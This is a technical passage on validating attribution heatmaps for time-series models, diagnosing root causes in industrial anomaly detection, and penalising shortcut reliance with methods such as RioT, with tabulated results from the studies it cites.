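Results for time series are mixed. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) tested nine methods on six time-series classification datasets. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP consistently did well, but heatmaps from LRP and Guided Backpropagation often stayed similar after randomisation. LIME and Kernel SHAP remove or alter parts of the input, so their results fit the finding in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) that such methods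 reliably pass the randomisation test.

Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Focus*, compared time-series models trained on real and shuffled labels. On handwriting trajectories, heatmaps from the two kinds of model had rank correlations of only about 0.05 to 0.2. But in a recording with one anomalous peak, Integrated Gradients still highlighted the peak in a model trained on shuffled labels. This could be because the peak stands out, although the model may also have used peaks to memorise individual recordings. Neither time-series study varied whether an artefact predicted the label, so they test whether the methods' explanations depend on the model, but not whether the methods can identify a shortcut.

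### Checks before reading a heatmap

The engineer can start with the randomisation check, keeping the signs of the attributions and using the network under audit, since results vary between networks and tasks. In a recent example with images, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM heatmaps lost their focus on the hand when the weights were random, and did not shift to the hand's outline. Sarpong and Commey note that passing the check is necessary but not enough to make an explanation useful.

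The second check compares the heatmap with a filter that uses no model. For a time series, two simple choices are the distance from the baseline and a one-dimensional edge filter:

$$|x_t - x'_t| \qquad \text{and} \qquad |x_{t-1} - 2x_t + x_{t+1}|$$

A frequency heatmap is compared with the recording's own spectrum. If the heatmap and the filter highlight the same places in the same proportions, the heatmap provides little evidence about what the model has learned. The highlighted part may still matter, because real faults can also be loud or sudden.

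In the leak example, each step of the spike is 20 times as far from the baseline as the dip but has an absolute score only 1.5 times as high, so the model responds much more strongly to the dip relative to its size. Dividing each score by the distance from the baseline recovers the gradients of −2, 0.15 and −0.15, but this becomes unstable for readings near the baseline.

The third check uses a control model. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects into pictures of scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Their *model contrast score* is the difference between the importance a method gives the object in one network and in the other. They compare networks because a method that scored every feature zero would otherwise seem to handle unimportant features perfectly.

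For a known artefact, the engineer can combine this idea with the paired test by calculating the RIW of the audited model $f$ and the control $g$ with the artefact ($x^{+}$) and without it ($x^{-}$):

$$C = \big[\mathrm{RIW}_f(x^{+}) - \mathrm{RIW}_f(x^{-})\big] - \big[\mathrm{RIW}_g(x^{+}) - \mathrm{RIW}_g(x^{-})\big]$$

Clark and colleagues' figures show how much the choice of control matters. The table gives the average rise in RIW when the mark is added.

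| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.74 | 0.65 | 1.19 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.02 | 0.72 | 1.88 |
| Edge filter | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

With the balanced networks as the control, $C$ is 0.09 for Integrated Gradients and 0.30 for LRP-αβ, so most of the rise does not come from the shortcut. With the networks trained without marks as the control, $C$ is negative for both methods, which would wrongly suggest that the confounded networks rely on the mark less than the control networks do. The control networks therefore need to be trained on data that contain the artefact equally often in both classes. If the original recordings are free of hum, the engineer can add recorded hum to a random half of the recordings of worn motors and a random half of those of healthy motors.

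An engineer can build such a control only if the artefact is known, and in that case the paired test on the model's output measures reliance more directly. Comparing the heatmaps can then help locate where the model picks up the artefact, such as in one channel or in the seconds before start-up. If the artefact is unknown, the engineer can still use the filter and randomisation checks.

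## From attribution to root cause

A heatmap that passes these checks shows which readings a model responded to, but an engineer with a broken plant wants to know which part to repair. *Root-cause analysis* looks for the variable whose own mechanism changed and set off an anomaly, rather than the variables that only passed it on. In a water plant, a stuck valve may be the root cause, and the later changes in flow, pressure and tank level are its effects. In a computer system, one overloaded service can slow down every service that waits for it.

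Many anomaly detectors predict the next readings from recent ones and raise an alarm when the total error gets too large. An attribution for such a detector scores each channel's share of the error, and a channel that shows a symptom can easily have a larger share than the channel where the problem started.

### Three sensors in a chain

Suppose sensor A measures how far a valve is open, B the flow behind it and C the pressure further on, each as a difference from its normal average. Apart from a little noise, the plant follows

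$$B = 2A, \qquad C = 3B$$

In normal operation, A has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the noise added to B and C has standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. Then the valve sticks and A shifts by 1. Both equations still hold, so B rises by 2 and C by 6.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Squared shift | 1 | 4 | 36 |
| Share of the total | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| Shift divided by normal spread | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
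| Residual (shift that the previous sensor doesn't explain) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A detector that adds up squared deviations attributes 88 per cent of the anomaly to C, two steps away from the valve. Dividing each deviation by the sensor's normal spread corrects for differences in scale, but the three sensors then nearly tie, and noise could put any of them first. Only the residuals single out A. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a *conditional outlier score*, which measures how unexpected a value is given the values of its direct causes.

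Residuals work here because the change really travelled down the chain. If flow meter B only reads 2 units too high, the real flow and the pressure stay normal. B's residual is 2, but C's is 0 − 3 × 2 = −6. Each residual is 20 times its normal spread, so the healthy pressure sensor C looks as faulty as the broken flow meter.

A logging artefact can do more damage. Suppose the logger switches to a fast recording mode whenever C passes its alarm limit, and then adds 10 to a fourth channel, D, the temperature of the control room. D normally has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it shifts by 20 standard deviations and now accounts for 71 per cent of the squared deviations. Its residual is just as extreme, because the causal graph has no arrow from the pressure to the control-room temperature. All three scores therefore rank D first in every fault that sets off the alarm. Adding the arrow afterwards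 doesn't help much if the normal data contain no examples of the fast mode from which to learn the equation.

### How often attributions find the attacked channel

Fung, Zeng and Bauer tested attributions on industrial control systems in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, presented at a security conference in 2024. Attacks suit this test because the manipulated channel is the known root cause. The researchers used 47 attacks, involving 67 manipulated channels, on SWaT and WADI, two working water testbeds in Singapore. They also used 89 manipulations of a simulated chemical plant.

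They trained five detectors and first ranked the channels by raw error at the moment of the alarm, as in earlier work. The table covers only the manipulations that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Manipulations noticed | Attacked channel ranked first | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (AR) | 128 | 8% | 35% |
| PASAD (statistical) | 130 | 18% | 47% |
| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 68% |
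| GRU network | 86 | 30% | 72% |
| LSTM network | 113 | 24% | 66% |

An earlier study reported success for eight of ten attacks, but SWaT contains 32. The first two detectors model each channel separately, which probably explains their poor results. When the plant reacts to an attack, they can't detect that a change in one channel follows from a change in another.

The researchers then adapted eight attribution methods and kept the best three: the plain gradient, SHAP and LEMNA, which fits simple models around the input. At the moment of the alarm, these methods placed the attacked channel 19 to 26 per cent of the way down the list on average, which was worse than the 14 to 19 per cent for raw error with the same three networks.

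Timing explains much of this. The networks look at the last 50 time steps. If the alarm comes early, most of that window is still normal, and if it comes late, many other channels have already reacted. In one SWaT attack on a chemical sensor, the false reading alone didn't trigger the alarm, which came more than 100 seconds later, after the rest of the plant had responded. When Fung and colleagues instead used a window that began exactly with the attack, LEMNA placed the attacked channel 8 to 11 per cent of the way down its ranking. It did about as well on attacks that the detector had missed.

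Nobody knows in advance when a real attack will start, so these figures show what an engineer might achieve by analysing stored data afterwards. Raw error worked better for sensors, while the attribution methods worked better for continuously adjustable actuators such as valves. The attribution methods did much worse on actuators that are either on or off. A weighted average of raw error, gradient and LEMNA beat each of them, although the researchers chose the weights using the same attacks.

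### How a healthy sensor gets the blame

Later work has shown that the problem goes beyond timing. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) applied the Shapley value to a nearly ideal detector, which scores a set of readings by how improbable they are in normal operation. They proved that when sensors are independent, each sensor's Shapley value is a constant times that sensor's own score, so the extra computation has no benefit. When two sensors were correlated and only one was faulty, a test based on the Shapley value could flag the healthy sensor with a probability approaching 1 as the fault grew.

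The reason is visible in the formula. If both sensors are standardised and have a correlation of $\rho$, the healthy sensor's Shapley value is, apart from a constant,

$$\phi_1 = \frac{x_1^2}{4} + \frac{(x_1 - \rho x_2)^2}{4(1-\rho^2)}$$

The second term measures how badly the two readings fit together, and it grows when either one is wrong. With $\rho = 0.9$, a healthy reading of 0 and a faulty one of 5, the healthy sensor scores 26.6, compared with an average of 0.5 in normal operation. The faulty sensor scores 39.1. Ranking the sensors by score would find the fault in this case, but a separate threshold for each sensor would raise two alarms, one of them false. Looking at each sensor alone avoids the false alarm, but it doesn't help in the valve example, where all three sensors did change.

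### Comparing with similar normal states

When SHAP fills in a channel regardless of the others, the detector may react to combinations that the plant never produces, such as an open valve with no flow. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, choose the replacements more carefully. For an alarm score $f$ and a window of readings $W$, channel $j$ gets

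$$\phi_j = \mathbb{E}\big[f(W) - f(W_{-j}, W'_j)\big], \qquad W'_j \sim p(W_j \mid W_{-j})$$

Here $W_{-j}$ is the other channels' readings, and $W'_j$ is values that channel $j$ normally has alongside such readings. In practice, a neural network or UMAP compresses each window to a few numbers. The software then finds the three normal windows most similar in the other channels, copies channel $j$ from each, and averages the drop in the alarm score.

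The table shows the share of true causes found among the top three or ten channels. SWaT has 51 channels and MSDS, a set of measurements from a cloud-computing system, has ten. The last row is calculated from those numbers.

| Method | SWaT, top 3 | SWaT, top 10 | MSDS, top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar normal states, neural network | 0.537 | 0.694 | 0.948 |
| Similar normal states, UMAP | 0.481 | 0.638 | 0.956 |
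| ShaTS (SHAP for time series) | 0.393 | 0.601 | 0.915 |
| AERCA (learned causal relations) | 0.290 | 0.455 | 0.908 |
| CIRCA (causal graph) | 0.000 | 0.300 | 0.860 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.138 | 0.311 |
| Random order | 0.059 | 0.196 | 0.300 |

KernelSHAP did no better than chance on either dataset, which supports the criticism of arbitrary replacements. The lead over ShaTS on SWaT is less certain because it amounts to about five of 36 attacks. The better version found no true cause in its top three for 14 of the 36. Its result also depended on the window length, falling from 0.592 with 5 time steps to 0.287 with 200. In a trial on a blast furnace with over 100 sensors, process engineers confirmed the highlighted sensor groups in nearly all the anomalies they reviewed, but Mishra and colleagues don't report how many anomalies the engineers reviewed.

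The formula picks out a channel that disagrees with the others, but a root cause may not disagree with them. In the valve example, with the sum of squared deviations as the alarm score, A's opening of 1 is very close to the value expected from a flow of 2. Replacing it with its expected value lowers the score of 41 by only 0.07, and replacing B or C doesn't lower it at all. But if the flow meter, B, shows a false 2 while A and C stay at zero, replacing B lowers the score from 4 to 0.

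With real data, the search is also limited to the closest normal windows available. If these contain 70 per cent of each shift, the scores for A, B and C are 0.51, 2.04 and 18.36, so C again receives 88 per cent of the total. The method therefore suits falsified readings and broken sensors better than faults that spread through the plant. It would also give the logging artefact in D a high score, because nothing else in the plant accounts for D's shift.

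### Interventions within the normal range

Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) add a causal test in *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions*. Their method, IDI, starts from a known causal graph and equations fitted to normal data. It counts a variable as a root cause only if the variable's reading is anomalous while those of its direct causes are normal, and setting the variable to a normal value would have made the target normal too.

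For the chain, with C as the target, only A meets the first condition, because B and C each have an anomalous cause. To check the second, IDI sets A to a normal value $a$ and works out what B and then C would have been. One way is a *counterfactual*, which keeps the noise that was present during the fault. IDI instead draws fresh noise $\tilde\varepsilon$ from normal operation. With $\hat f$ as the fitted equation for B, the two estimates are

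$$\hat B_{\text{counterfactual}} = \hat f(a) + \big[B - \hat f(A)\big], \qquad \hat B_{\text{IDI}} = \hat f(a) + \tilde\varepsilon$$

The counterfactual calculation uses $\hat f(A)$ at the faulty reading, which lies outside the data used to fit the equation. Suppose the fitted curve flattens out there and predicts a flow of 1.6 where the true relationship gives 2. The calculation treats the missing 0.4 as noise and adds it back, so B still looks too high after the repair. IDI evaluates the curve only at normal readings, and its error is limited mainly by the size of the normal noise. But more data does not remove this error, whereas counterfactuals become exact if the fitted equations do.

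On PetShop, a benchmark of slowdowns in a cloud application, the share of root causes ranked first was as follows.

| Method | Low latency | High latency | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals for every node | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| First condition, then counterfactuals | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| IDI | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Graph traversal using only the first condition | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

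Filtering the candidates accounts for most of the improvement over plain counterfactuals, and a simple graph traversal does nearly as well as IDI. The fresh noise matters more in simulations with complicated equations. In the hardest setting with several root causes, IDI ranked 63 per cent correctly, compared with 12 per cent for the same filter followed by counterfactuals.

IDI assumes that no path to the target contains more than one root cause. If the valve and the flow meter both fail, the filter discards the flow meter because the valve before it is anomalous. The filter can also pick the wrong sensor when a fault is mild. The three sensors' standardised shifts are almost equal, so noise could leave A just below the threshold and B just above it, which would make B the candidate. A correct graph does protect against the logging artefact, because IDI considers only variables upstream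 of the target and no arrow leads from the control-room temperature to the pressure.

### When the graph is wrong

Reversing one arrow in the graph can change the diagnosis. If the arrow runs from flow (B) to valve opening (A), nothing in the graph explains B's shift, while A's reading is about what B predicts, so B is diagnosed as the root cause. Correlations alone can't determine the arrow's direction from normal data, because both graphs imply that A and C are unrelated once B is known. A graph learned from data can also contain arrows that exist only because two sensors drifted over the same weeks.

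Tonon, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *RADICE* that drawing the graph by hand is often unrealistic too, because different teams control different parts of a large system. Their method learns a graph but accepts partial knowledge. For example, experts can assign each component a level, and no component can then cause one on a lower level. Someone who knows only that the valve comes before the flow meter could fix the reversed arrow this way.

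Control loops make the problem harder, since the pressure may also regulate the valve. Schkoda (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*, shows that root causes in such systems can be shortlisted without a known graph. The shortlist contains the true root causes and any of their direct causes that form a loop with them. The result requires linear equations and a strong disturbance that spreads the way normal changes do.

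Results on the SWaT testbed can differ widely. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports that its causal model identified the main cause of anomalies 29.7 per cent better than existing explanation methods, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.837 (1 would mean that the true cause always came first). In Mishra and colleagues' tests, the graph-based method CIRCA found no true cause in its top three. The two studies may have scored methods against different lists of true causes. For attack 1, *Causal Digital Twins* names the tank-level sensor LIT101, while Mishra and colleagues list the valve MV101, which would make the tank level a symptom. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), which evaluated 21 root-cause methods, warns that results on synthetic data may not carry over to real systems.

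### Hidden causes

Even a correct graph of the recorded variables can mislead if an unrecorded variable influences two of them. Suppose the inlet water pressure, $H$, accounts for half of the valve's normal variance and also adds directly to the flow, so $B = 2A + H$. An equation fitted to normal data has a slope of 2.5 instead of 2, because a wider opening usually comes with a higher $H$. When the valve sticks and $A$ shifts by 1, $B$ rises by 2, but the fitted equation predicts 2.5. The residual of −0.5 is about three times its normal spread, so the flow meter looks broken even though it is working.

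Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conditional Independence*, use a test that sometimes resolves this ambiguity. Let $X$ be a known root cause, $Y$ a suspect that depends on it, and $F$ a label that is 0 in normal operation and 1 during the fault. If $Y$'s own mechanism is intact, $F$ can influence $Y$ only through $X$. For variables with two values, this implies

$$P(X=x, Y=y \mid F=0) + P(X=x, Y=1-y \mid F=1) \leq 1$$

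For example, suppose the valve is open and the flow low in 90 per cent of normal recordings, while the valve is open and the flow high in 80 per cent of faulty ones. If the flow's mechanism were unchanged, these two proportions could add up to at most 1, because the same hidden conditions can't make the flow both low and high with the valve open. They add up to 1.7, so the mechanism must have changed. If the sum were below 1, the root cause could be the valve alone or the valve together with the flow meter.

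For more complicated systems, their method trains neural causal models to reproduce the normal and the faulty data while holding one variable's mechanism fixed. In theory, if no model succeeds, that variable must be a root cause. In practice, the failure may also mean that the network didn't train well. On two microservice benchmarks, the method ranked the true cause first in 88 and 78 per cent of cases, compared with 75 and 71 per cent for the best alternative.

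Caetano, Arone and Maciel (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs*, learn a graph that marks uncertain arrows and possible hidden causes. Where the data can't determine the effect of the fault on a variable, they calculate one range for normal operation and another for the fault, and score the variable by how far the ends of the range move. They can then rank every candidate, but a high score doesn't prove that the fault affected the variable. If a probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6 before the fault and between 0.3 and 0.9 during it, the score is 0.3, although the true value could be 0.4 both times.

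### Comparing the equations before and after

Another approach looks only for relationships that changed, without building the full graph. Ruer, Loranchet and colleagues extended it to time series in August 2026, in *Root Cause Analysis via Difference Graph Discovery from Linear Time-Series Data*. A *difference graph* has an arrow from one series to another wherever the strength of the direct effect differs between the normal and faulty periods. The series the arrow points to is then a root cause.

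The algorithms start with a possible link between every pair of series, including their earlier values. For each pair, they regress one series on the other and on various sets of the remaining series, separately for each period. If the pair's coefficient is the same in both periods for any of these sets, they remove the link. Time order gives the direction of delayed effects, and other tests, such as whether the residual variance changed, determine some of the remaining directions.

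This approach finds nothing in the valve example because the coefficients 2 and 3 are the same before and after the fault. Ruer and colleagues look for faults that change the effect of one variable on another, which they distinguish from faults like this one that change a variable's own noise. Their approach would suit a partly blocked pipe that changed $B = 2A$ to $B = A$.

The algorithms' one test on real data with a known answer used eight series from an IT monitoring system. The algorithms found the expected root cause, the component that writes data to a search engine, along with three false positives. Picking four of the eight series at random would include the right one half the time. A second example, from intensive care, had no known correct answer.

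The approach assumes linear effects, stable behaviour within each period, correct labels for the two periods and no hidden causes. If the water pressure $H$ is unrecorded, a fault might only make the valve flutter, quadrupling the part of the valve's variance that doesn't come from $H$. The fitted slope would then change from 2.5 to 2.2, and the fault would be wrongly attributed to the flow. Recording noise has a similar effect. If the logger's fast mode adds noise to A with the same variance as A itself, the slope from A to B falls from 2 to 1, the same change that the blocked pipe causes.

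### Evidence before naming a cause

The engineer should first check the suspicious reading against a second instrument, a manual measurement or the logger's settings to see whether the control room really warmed up. If a channel jumps at the same moment the recording mode changes, the jump may be an artefact, however high the channel's attribution score.

The order of events is the next piece of evidence. A cause can't come after its effect, so the engineer should look for the first departure from normal in the stored data instead of relying on the time of the alarm. This requires synchronised clocks and a sampling rate fast enough to show which change came first. Noise can also hide a small early change, so the first visible change isn't always the first to occur.

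The candidate should also survive reasonable changes to the analysis. If it depends on one uncertain arrow, the engineer can repeat the calculation with the arrow reversed and consider which unrecorded influences might move two of the sensors together. Injecting known faults into a simulator or test rig also shows how often the method finds them. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) found that its method could perform poorly when the disturbance was smaller than the normal noise, so the injected faults should include weak ones. The tests should also include a harmless switch to the logger's fast mode, to check whether the method identifies D as the cause.

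The strongest evidence comes from changing the plant itself, in this case the valve rather than sensor A's reading. If flow and pressure return to normal when the engineer frees the valve, but not when they leave it stuck and adjust something else, the valve is very likely the cause. One recovery could be a coincidence, so where it is safe, the engineer should briefly bring the fault back and remove it again. To test the artefact, the engineer can switch the logger to its fast mode while the plant is healthy. If D jumps and the pressure doesn't change, D is not the cause.

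When nobody can safely intervene, a shortlist of possible causes reflects the uncertainty better than a single name, and operators may prefer it. Fung and colleagues asked seven people who work with control systems to rate hypothetical outputs from 1 to 5. A list of 20 channels that omitted the true cause 5 per cent of the time scored 4.4, while a list of two that omitted it 20 per cent of the time scored 2.9.

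## Removing the reliance and checking that it is gone

Once a paired test has shown that the motor model relies on hum, the engineer can edit the hum out of the recordings, add it to both classes, give more weight to recordings that don't fit its correlation with wear, or penalise the model for using it. The choice depends mostly on the engineer's data and knowledge.

### Choosing a repair

When the artefact is separate from the signal, the simplest repair is to remove it and retrain the model. Deleting a column of patient ID numbers loses none of the signal, but filtering out hum can also remove signs of an unbalanced rotor. The same edit has to run on every recording the model receives in use.

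If the engineer can't remove the artefact cleanly but can reproduce it, they can add it to training examples from both classes, as Müller and Debus did with speech watermarks. This approach suits hum, although the fix may work only for the kinds of hum used in training.

Reweighting needs some recordings of worn motors without hum and healthy motors with it. Suppose 95 of 100 worn recordings have hum. Giving each of the other five 19 times the weight balances the two groups, but a mislabelled recording among those five then counts as much as 19 of the others. A large network may also memorise the five recordings instead of learning about wear, a risk that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes. If no such recordings exist, the engineer has to make new ones. This is slow, but it is the most dependable repair because it also breaks the label's link with traces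 of the test bench that nobody noticed.

A penalty is useful when the engineer can neither edit the recordings cleanly nor make new ones, for example because the machine no longer exists. Someone has to mark where the artefact is, and the training software must have access to the model's gradients. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, favour penalties and direct edits to a trained model because full retraining often takes too many resources to repeat for every new artefact.

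### How Right on Time penalises an explanation

The most developed penalty for time series comes from Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2025), in *Right on Time*. Their method, RioT, computes an explanation of each prediction during training and adds a penalty if the explanation gives importance to marked parts of the recording. The explanation is a modified version of Integrated Gradients:

$$e_t(x) = |x_t - x'_t|\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_t}\,d\alpha$$

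RioT takes the absolute value of the difference $x_t - x'_t$, so a score no longer changes sign when the reading is below the baseline. The baseline $x'$ is zero, the average reading in standardised data. A forecasting model has one output for each of the $W$ future steps, so RioT averages the explanations for the $W$ outputs.

The annotator supplies a mask $a(x)$, which is 1 at suspicious time steps and 0 elsewhere. A mask of zeros means that nobody has marked anything in that recording. Over $D$ recordings, the time penalty is

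$$L_{\text{time}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{x}\sum_t \big(a_t(x)\,e_t(x)\big)^2$$

Hum has no particular place in time, so RioT also takes the Fourier transform $\hat e(x)$ of the explanation and lets the annotator mark frequencies. The transform has a real and an imaginary part, each with its own mask:

$$L_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{x}\sum_k \Big[\big(\hat a^{\text{re}}_k\,\mathrm{Re}\,\hat e_k\big)^2 + \big(\hat a^{\text{im}}_k\,\mathrm{Im}\,\hat e_k\big)^2\Big]$$

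Training then minimises the ordinary error plus the two penalties:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{time}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{freq}}$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much accuracy the training may give up to keep the marked scores low.

The change to Integrated Gradients matters for the frequency penalty but not for the time penalty, which squares the scores and so removes their sign. With ordinary Integrated Gradients, the transformed scores for 50 hertz hum peak at 100 hertz, so a mask at 50 hertz would miss them. In the eight-step example from the section on time and frequency, the modified scores are negative in the second half of the wave, and their transform peaks at the wave's own frequency, with a component about a sixth as strong at three times that frequency. In real recordings, the factor $|x_t - x'_t|$ also mixes in other frequencies, so the mask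 captures the model's use of hum only approximately.

The penalty slows training because it contains gradients with respect to the input, and updating the model requires differentiating those gradients with respect to the model's weights. The software can compute the required product without building the full matrix of second derivatives, and Kraus and colleagues found the extra computation manageable even for large models. For a related penalty in image models, Delzer and Bender found that each pass through the training data took 10 to 100 per cent longer.

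### Results with planted artefacts

Kraus and colleagues planted artefacts in the training data of four classification datasets and left the test data clean. For the time artefact, they replaced part of each recording with a sine wave whose frequency depended on the class. For the frequency artefact, they added such a wave to the whole recording. They tested FCN, a convolutional network, and OFA, which adapts a pretrained language model to time series. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over classes and five training runs. Arrows show the change from ordinary training to training with the penalty.

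| Model and dataset | Trained without artefact | Time artefact | Frequency artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, Fault Detection A | 0.99 | 0.74 → 0.93 | 0.87 → 0.90 |
| FCN, FordA | 0.91 | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.73 → 0.83 |
| FCN, FordB | 0.76 | 0.63 → 0.68 | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| FCN, Sleep | 0.62 | 0.10 → 0.54 | 0.27 → 0.45 |
| OFA, Fault Detection A | 0.98 | 0.53 → 0.98 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| OFA, FordA | 0.87 | 0.50 → 0.85 | 0.65 → 0.85 |
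| OFA, FordB | 0.70 | 0.52 → 0.65 | 0.56 → 0.64 |
| OFA, Sleep | 0.64 | 0.21 → 0.58 | 0.24 → 0.49 |

The penalty recovered between a quarter and all of the lost accuracy in all 16 cases. The smallest recovery was for FCN with the frequency artefact on Fault Detection A.

For forecasting, the time artefact was a copy of the future values, placed at the start of the input in every second training example. Kraus and colleagues compare this with a transmission fault that duplicates data. The frequency artefact was an impulse repeated at regular intervals in both the input and the values to be predicted. The mean squared errors on Energy, the dataset where the copied values did the most damage, were as follows.

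| Model | Trained without artefact | Copied future values | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBEATS | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| PatchTST | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| TiDE | 0.26 | 1.19 | 0.52 |

Even after the repair, the errors were about twice those of models trained on clean data. With the impulses, however, TiDE's error on Energy fell from 0.34 to 0.21, slightly lower than when it was trained on clean data. Kraus and colleagues suggest that the impulses acted as extra variation in the training data. On another dataset, ETTM1, they give the improvement for TiDE as 14 per cent, but they also report that its error fell from 0.69 to 0.49, which is a 29 per cent improvement.

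A simpler remedy is to stop training as soon as the error on clean validation data stops falling. For FCN with the time artefact on Fault Detection A, this worked almost as well as the penalty, with an accuracy of 0.91 compared with 0.93. For OFA, early stopping gave an accuracy of only 0.67, compared with 0.98 for the penalty.

Both remedies used validation data without the artefact, which RioT used to choose the weight of its penalty. An engineer whose worn motors were all recorded on the bench with hum has no such data. The penalty can therefore reduce the number of clean recordings the engineer needs, but the engineer still needs some.

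### The press line

The planted artefacts are easy to mark exactly. To test a natural shortcut, Kraus and colleagues recorded P2S, a dataset from a high-speed press that draws metal parts from a strip. A sensor measures the force during each stroke, and the task is to tell normal strokes from defective ones. The researchers produced the defects by changing the stiffness of the springs that hold the metal down, which made the parts tear. They recorded 2,264 strokes over 12 runs, with one normal and one defective run at each of six speeds.

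Production speed doesn't affect the quality of the parts, but it changes friction and impact and therefore the force curve. The training data linked it completely with the label, and the test data reversed the link:

| | Normal strokes | Defective strokes |
|---|---|---|
| Training speeds, strokes per minute | 80, 100, 150 | 175, 200, 225 |
| Test speeds, strokes per minute | 175, 200, 225 | 80, 100, 150 |

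A model that used only speed would get every test stroke wrong. FCN averaged an accuracy of 0.66, so it must also have used real signs of the defect. An expert had marked four regions of the curve that vary with speed. Penalising the two middle regions, where the drawing of the metal starts and ends, raised accuracy to 0.78. The heatmaps then showed importance in other speed-dependent regions, and penalising all four raised accuracy to 0.82.

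The penalty fairly clearly helps, but it is unclear whether the larger mask adds anything. Across the five training runs, the standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.14 without the penalty, 0.05 with two regions and 0.06 with four. The increase from 0.78 to 0.82 with the larger mask is only about one standard error.

When the training data contained normal and defective runs at the same speeds, FCN reached 0.95. That figure comes from different test runs, so the remaining gap of 0.13 is only approximate, but the gap suggests that a few extra press runs would have corrected the model better than the penalty did. The four masks cover about 27 per cent of the curve, so the penalty may also have kept the network from using some real signs of the defect.

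### Two artefacts at once

A model that can no longer use one artefact may switch to another. Kraus and colleagues planted both the time and the frequency artefact in Sleep and trained FCN with each penalty separately and with both.

| Training | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on clean test data |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Time penalty only | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Frequency penalty only | 1.00 | 0.04 |
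| Both penalties | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| No artefacts in the data | 0.68 | 0.62 |

With only one penalty, the network could still use the other artefact to classify nearly all the training recordings. The frequency penalty alone made the test result worse. An engineer who removed the hum but left the echo of the room could easily get the same outcome. The training accuracy of 0.94 is a useful warning here, because it is far above the 0.68 that the network reached without artefacts to use.

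The forecasting results were less extreme. TiDE's test error on Energy fell from 0.74 to 0.61 with the time penalty, to 0.55 with the frequency penalty and to 0.47 with both.

### How much marking it takes

An expert doesn't have to mark every recording. Masks on 5 per cent of the training data raised FCN's accuracy with the time artefact on Fault Detection A from 0.74 to 0.88, and masks on all of it raised accuracy to 0.93. On Sleep, 5 per cent worked almost as well as 100 per cent (0.53 and 0.54). But for TiDE on ETTM1, 5 per cent left the error from the copied future values at 0.54, while full masks lowered it to 0.48.

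Kraus and colleagues also replaced some of the marks with random ones, and performance fell only slightly with up to 10 per cent of the marks wrong. This suggests that the method can tolerate careless mistakes, which fall in different places and partly average out. It is weaker evidence about what happens when an expert misunderstands the machine and marks the same real sign of wear in every recording, because the penalty would then train the model to ignore that sign.

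### Can the explanation improve while the shortcut remains?

RioT lowers an attribution score, but a low score doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the input. In forecasting, the score is averaged over the predicted values, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose a model predicts two future values and uses a marked reading $x$ to raise the first by $3x$ and lower the second by $3x$. The scores for the two outputs are $3|x|$ and $-3|x|$, so their average and the penalty are both zero, even though both forecasts still depend on the artefact.

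The factor $|x_t - x'_t|$, which also makes attributions favour readings that stand out, causes another gap. If the artefact is a flat stretch at the average reading, the factor is zero there, so a mask over that stretch has no effect, however much the model relies on its flatness.

A cleaner heatmap after training with RioT is weak evidence of a repair, because the training optimised the heatmap itself. Accuracy on clean test data is better evidence. OFA could not have risen from 0.53 to 0.98 on Fault Detection A if it had still needed the sine wave.

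However, clean test data can't show what the model does when the artefact is present. A model could pass by using the sine wave when there is one and the real signal otherwise. This may have happened in some cases. After the time penalty, FCN classified 99 per cent of the FordA training recordings correctly, compared with 92 per cent when it was trained without any artefact. The extra 7 points could come from overfitting or from leftover use of the artefact. The press test is stricter because it pairs each speed with the opposite label, and the repair was less complete on that test.

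The penalty can also suppress causal features along with the spurious ones, as Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) show sometimes happens with methods of this kind in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*. Pahde and colleagues call the same problem "collateral damage" when an edit to a trained model removes a valid feature that the model represents together with the artefact. They describe a variant that limits the damage by applying the edit only for inputs that seem to contain the artefact.

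### Comparing the repairs

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five repairs on the same biased image classifiers. They measured the *average group accuracy*, which gives equal weight to each of the four combinations of class and spurious feature. The five methods work as follows:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, on equal numbers of pictures from each combination.
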